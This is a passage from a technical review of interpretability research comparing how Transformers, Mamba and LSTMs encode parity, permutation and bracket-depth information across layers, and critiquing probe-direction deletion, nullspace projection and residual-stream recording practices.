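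| Permutations | LSTM | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.263 | 1.000 |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 0.811 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 0.732 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On parity, probe accuracy rises gradually across the Transformer's layers, while in Mamba it is low in the early layers and becomes almost perfect only at the last one. On bracket depth, accuracy is at ceiling from the Transformer's first layer but rises gradually in Mamba. Jiang calls this a reversal because the network with the gradual profile on one task has the abrupt profile on the other.

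The Transformer matches or beats Mamba at every layer on both parity and bracket depth, so their order does not reverse between these two tasks. Some of its lead on parity may be chance, since its score at layer 3 ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across the four copies. On permutations, Mamba is slightly ahead from layer 2 on. Bracket depth becomes readable much earlier than parity or the permutation answer in every network, which is the clearest pattern in the table.

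This is probably because depth is easy to compute from counts. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, the average over "( [ ] (" is 0.5, and multiplying by the number of symbols, four, gives the depth, 2. A single attention layer can compute such an average. In the first version of the paper, Jiang found that all four attention heads in the Transformer's first layer did something close to this. Parity also depends on a count, but the answer flips with every additional 1, so the network needs a further, nonlinear step.

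The difference on brackets is easier to see in deeper, pretrained models. Jiang fine-tuned the Transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M to count open brackets in Python code. Probe accuracy came within one point of its maximum at 55% of Pythia's depth and 83% of Mamba's.

### Why the reversal is no longer the main result

The first version of Jiang's paper made the reversal its main result. Its proposed explanation was that parity and permutations require a running state that each symbol updates, whereas attention can gather the evidence for bracket depth all at once. The current version presents the reversal only as the observation that motivated the study.

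One reason for the change is that the grouping was wrong, because depth is also a running state. It rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing one. Jiang checked this rule at 17,844 positions and found no exceptions. The profiles still differ between tasks, but the old explanation can't be used to predict which profile a new task will have.

Jiang also wrote down predictions for the profiles of three new tasks before training any networks. The score here summarises each profile in one number, which is higher the earlier the answer becomes readable.

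| New task | Predicted score | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying digits in base-4 addition | Below 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Three counters modulo 3 | Below 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| The second-innermost open bracket | Above 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

A prediction counted as correct only if it held for both architectures, and none of the three did. For two of them, one architecture met the threshold and the other narrowly missed it. The prediction for carrying was far off, perhaps because most of the answer can be determined from the current column of digits. Jiang dropped both the classification and the claim that it could predict profiles.

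### One architecture, several profiles

A more controlled experiment in the current version changes only what the networks learn to output. Some networks learned to give the type of the innermost open bracket, and others learned to give the depth, all on the same bracket strings. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type at the same positions. The test compared strings with the same count of each bracket and the same last four symbols, so a probe that relied on either clue would score exactly 50%.

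| Trained to output | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Transformer | 53.0% | 72.8% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Type | Mamba | 57.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| Depth | Transformer | 49.8% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Depth | Mamba | 50.0% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 49.6% |

The networks trained on depth have an almost flat profile for the type, although they have the same architecture and inputs as the networks trained on the type. Even the choice of which positions have training labels can change a profile. The Transformer that reached 72.8% at layer 2 was trained with labels only at the kind of position that Jiang later probed. A Transformer trained with labels at a random 2% of positions, far fewer in total, reached 98.3% at the same layer.

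Two Transformers can also solve the same task in different ways. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained Transformers to compose permutations and found that they learned one of two mechanisms. With both mechanisms, probes at deeper layers could read the result of longer sequences. But networks using one of them first computed whether the permutation was odd or even, at around the second layer. With three objects, that narrows the six possible orders to three, and a probe at that layer gave the right answer a probability of about one third.

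Transformers trained on brackets vary in a similar way. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer Transformers that all reached at least 97% accuracy but had very different attention patterns. Most did not focus on the last unclosed bracket, where one might expect attention to go. They also proved, for a simplified two-layer model, that even uniform attention can solve the task if the contributions of the two brackets in each matched pair cancel out.

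There is also some evidence of task dependence in ordinary language models. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four instruction-tuned models and found that information about some task categories, such as spatial navigation, was readable at earlier layers than others. The study used only 215 prompts for 16 categories, so the exact order is uncertain.

A depth profile from one task is therefore weak evidence that the profile is characteristic of the architecture. At a minimum, the same difference between architectures should appear on several tasks and with several training targets. Li's comparison used one logic task with one target, so the jump in the verdict's readability at the Transformer's fourth layer may be specific to that task.

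Differences in training progress can also look like differences in architecture. Jiang repeated the experiment with bracket types and depths on models with 1.4 billion parameters. One Pythia run initially scored near chance and one Mamba run scored 80.8%, but they had learned the task to different degrees. When Jiang probed checkpoints with matched task accuracy, all four scored between 84% and 87%. The contrast between training on types and training on depth did not reappear at this size, so Jiang claims it only for the four-layer networks.

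### Recording the same tensor

Standard code does not return the residual stream at the end of a block in the same form for Mamba and a Transformer, even though this seems an obvious site for comparing them.

A Mamba block returns two tensors, its own output and the residual stream from before that output was added. The code postpones the addition to combine it with the next normalisation, as Modular's *RMSNormFusedResidual* does. The stream at the end of the block is the sum of the two tensors, so a researcher who saves only the residual records the stream from the end of the previous block.

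Jiang measured the distance between the wrong tensor and the right one, relative to the size of the vectors. It was 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at both ends, where the error was nearly as large as the vector. Claims about early or late readability often depend on these end layers.

For Transformers such as Pythia, the Hugging Face library returns the stream before each block, then adds one last entry after the final LayerNorm. Only that last entry is normalised, and this mismatch also affected Hoang and colleagues' measurements of token diversity. The library's Mamba code records the stream after each block, so entries with the same number in the two lists are one block apart.

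A mismatch between tensors changed one of Jiang's own conclusions. In the first version of the paper, Jiang trained the probe on one tensor but deleted its direction from another. On the bracket task, the resulting loss in pretrained Mamba was less than 5% at every layer, which suggested that no single layer was fragile. When Jiang used the same tensor for training and deletion, the largest loss was 46%.

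Defining the site by what it contains solves this. Jiang always reads the stream after a block and before any final normalisation. To change the stream there, the code calculates the block output needed to produce the new value. In the example above, changing the sum from 8 to 2 requires a block output of −3, because the residual is still 5.

### Why deleting one direction leaves the information in place

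Researchers often erase a probe's direction and conclude that the property was necessary to the network if accuracy falls, or irrelevant if it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the erasure removed the property from the layer. The forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* recommends this test for probes that detect refusal and sycophancy.

Suppose a layer stores a property *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network also reads the first coordinate, and stays the same if it reads the second. In both cases *y* is still in the layer, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs it.

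Jiang therefore trains a new probe after each deletion. In the Transformer's first layer on bracket depth, the new probe scored 1.000, the same as before. In Mamba's last layer on parity, the score was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. The new probe's score was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 trained networks. On brackets, the same deletion reduced the networks' task accuracy by close to a third, so accuracy can fall substantially even when a probe can still fully read the information.

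The example depends on the probe's direction. If the probe gave both copies equal weight, its direction would be (1, 1), and deleting that would leave (0, 0). In practice, standardisation can give a probe a poor direction for deletion. Suppose *h* = (*y*, 0.1*y*). Standardising makes the two coordinates equally large, and the probe might then weight them equally. In terms of the original activations, its direction is then (1, 10), because standardising scales up the second coordinate by ten relative to the first. Deleting this direction leaves about (0.98*y*, −0.098*y*), so the first coordinate hardly changes.

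Jiang found a case of this kind in pretrained Mamba on parity. Activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, whereas in most other cases they varied tens of times as much along the probe's direction. Deleting the direction reduced the model's performance by only 0.02%, but that doesn't show whether the model used parity.

Deleting a different single direction can work much better. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which deletes the direction of the difference between the class means. In the last example, that direction is (1, 0.1), and deleting it removes *y* entirely. One such projection removed gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method Jiang uses. Jiang's warning therefore applies to directions taken from a trained probe, and does not rule out that one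 direction can be enough.

### Iterative nullspace projection

The iterative method comes from *Null It Out* (2020). It trains a linear classifier for the property, deletes the classifier's directions, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does better than chance. Jiang then deletes all the collected directions while the network runs. Deleting many directions would harm almost any network, so the control is to delete the same number of random directions.

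The loss is the drop in task accuracy as a share of the network's original lead over chance, so 100% means that the network is reduced to guessing. The two pretrained models lost 71% and 89%, while random deletions cost them less than 3%. The four-layer networks had these average losses:

| Task | Network | Loss from the probes' directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 94.5% | 0.1% |
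| Parity | Mamba | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Permutations | Mamba | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 69.9% | 30.7% |

Jiang concludes that representations that looked irrelevant under single-direction deletion carry most of the task. The table supports this less strongly than it appears to. On parity and permutations, Jiang erased the answer at the last layer because it is most readable there. Only a normalisation and a linear output layer follow, so if no linear probe can recover the answer at that point, the output layer can hardly recover it either. A near-total loss is then almost guaranteed and mainly confirms that the erasure worked.

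The bracket results are a harder test because the erasure came earlier, so the remaining layers could have recovered the bracket depth nonlinearly. But the method had to delete most of the layer's 128 dimensions, and deleting that many random dimensions also did a lot of damage. The targeted deletion still did more, by about 35 points for the Transformer and 39 for Mamba.

Nullspace projection can also delete much more than its target. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical information from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. Its original accuracy was 94.1%. For detailed part-of-speech tags, the results were:

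| Method | Projections | Accuracy after removing the tags | Accuracy after random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

LEACE, another erasure method, provably removes all linear information about the property. With nullspace projection, random deletions did even more harm than targeted ones, so the drop to 14.6% is not evidence that BERT used the tags, but the results from the two gentler methods are. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct tags back to the altered model, it regained more accuracy after the gentler methods than after nullspace projection.

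Jiang's pretrained models pass the random control easily, but mean projection would be worth trying for the four-layer networks on brackets. It removes at most one direction per label, so at most 11 directions instead of most of the layer, and the random control should therefore do much less damage.

### The most readable layer is not always the most fragile one

Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at each layer of the pretrained models in turn. On bracket depth, the layer where the probe did best was never the layer where the deletion did the most damage:

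| Model | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most fragile layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 of 12 | 18.6% | 8 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 of 24 | 3.8% | 10 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 of 24 | 0.7% | 20 | 46.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, the two layers differ in every pretrained model, but this holds only for brackets. On parity and permutations, both peaks are at the last layer in Pythia-160M, and Mamba has no clearly fragile layer. The losses at the fragile layers have standard deviations of 19 to 23 points across four copies, so the exact positions of these layers are uncertain. Each deletion removes only one direction, so the results show where a network is sensitive to that direction, not where it depends on the information.

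Ties can make the choice of layer arbitrary. In the four-layer Mamba on brackets, probes were perfect at both layers 3 and 4. The automatic selection of the "best layer" picked layer 3 in two copies, where deletion lowered performance by 12% to 14%, and layer 4 in the other two, where deletion did not lower it. The copies looked inconsistent only because the measurements came from different layers. Jiang now uses the earliest layer within half a point of the best score.

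### Blocking a connection instead of deleting a direction

Researchers can also test what a network uses by blocking the route that information takes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied two-layer Transformers that had to close each bracket with the right type. Probes could read the nesting depth, but deleting the directions that encoded it had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

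This is strong evidence that these networks depend on that one connection, but the evidence that they ignore depth is weaker. A refitted probe would show whether the deletion had removed information about depth. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the deleted directions help attention find the right bracket. Wen and colleagues found a variety of attention patterns, so other Transformers may not depend on the same connection.

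Blocking a connection doesn't require a linear probe, but it is hard to apply across architectures because Mamba has no attention to block. Erasure works in both Transformers and Mamba, but only for information that a linear probe can decode. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether they are equal. Both classes then have the same mean, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing and nullspace projection removes nothing. A later layer could still compute the property from the two coordinates.

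Something similar may affect Mamba's profile on brackets. In the first version of the paper, a nonlinear probe beat the linear one by about 6 points at Mamba's first layer, but by less than a point at the Transformer's. Part of Mamba's apparent delay therefore comes from a difference in how it encodes bracket depth. Jiang leaves erasing nonlinear information as an open problem. The deletion results also come from small models, the largest with 410 million parameters.
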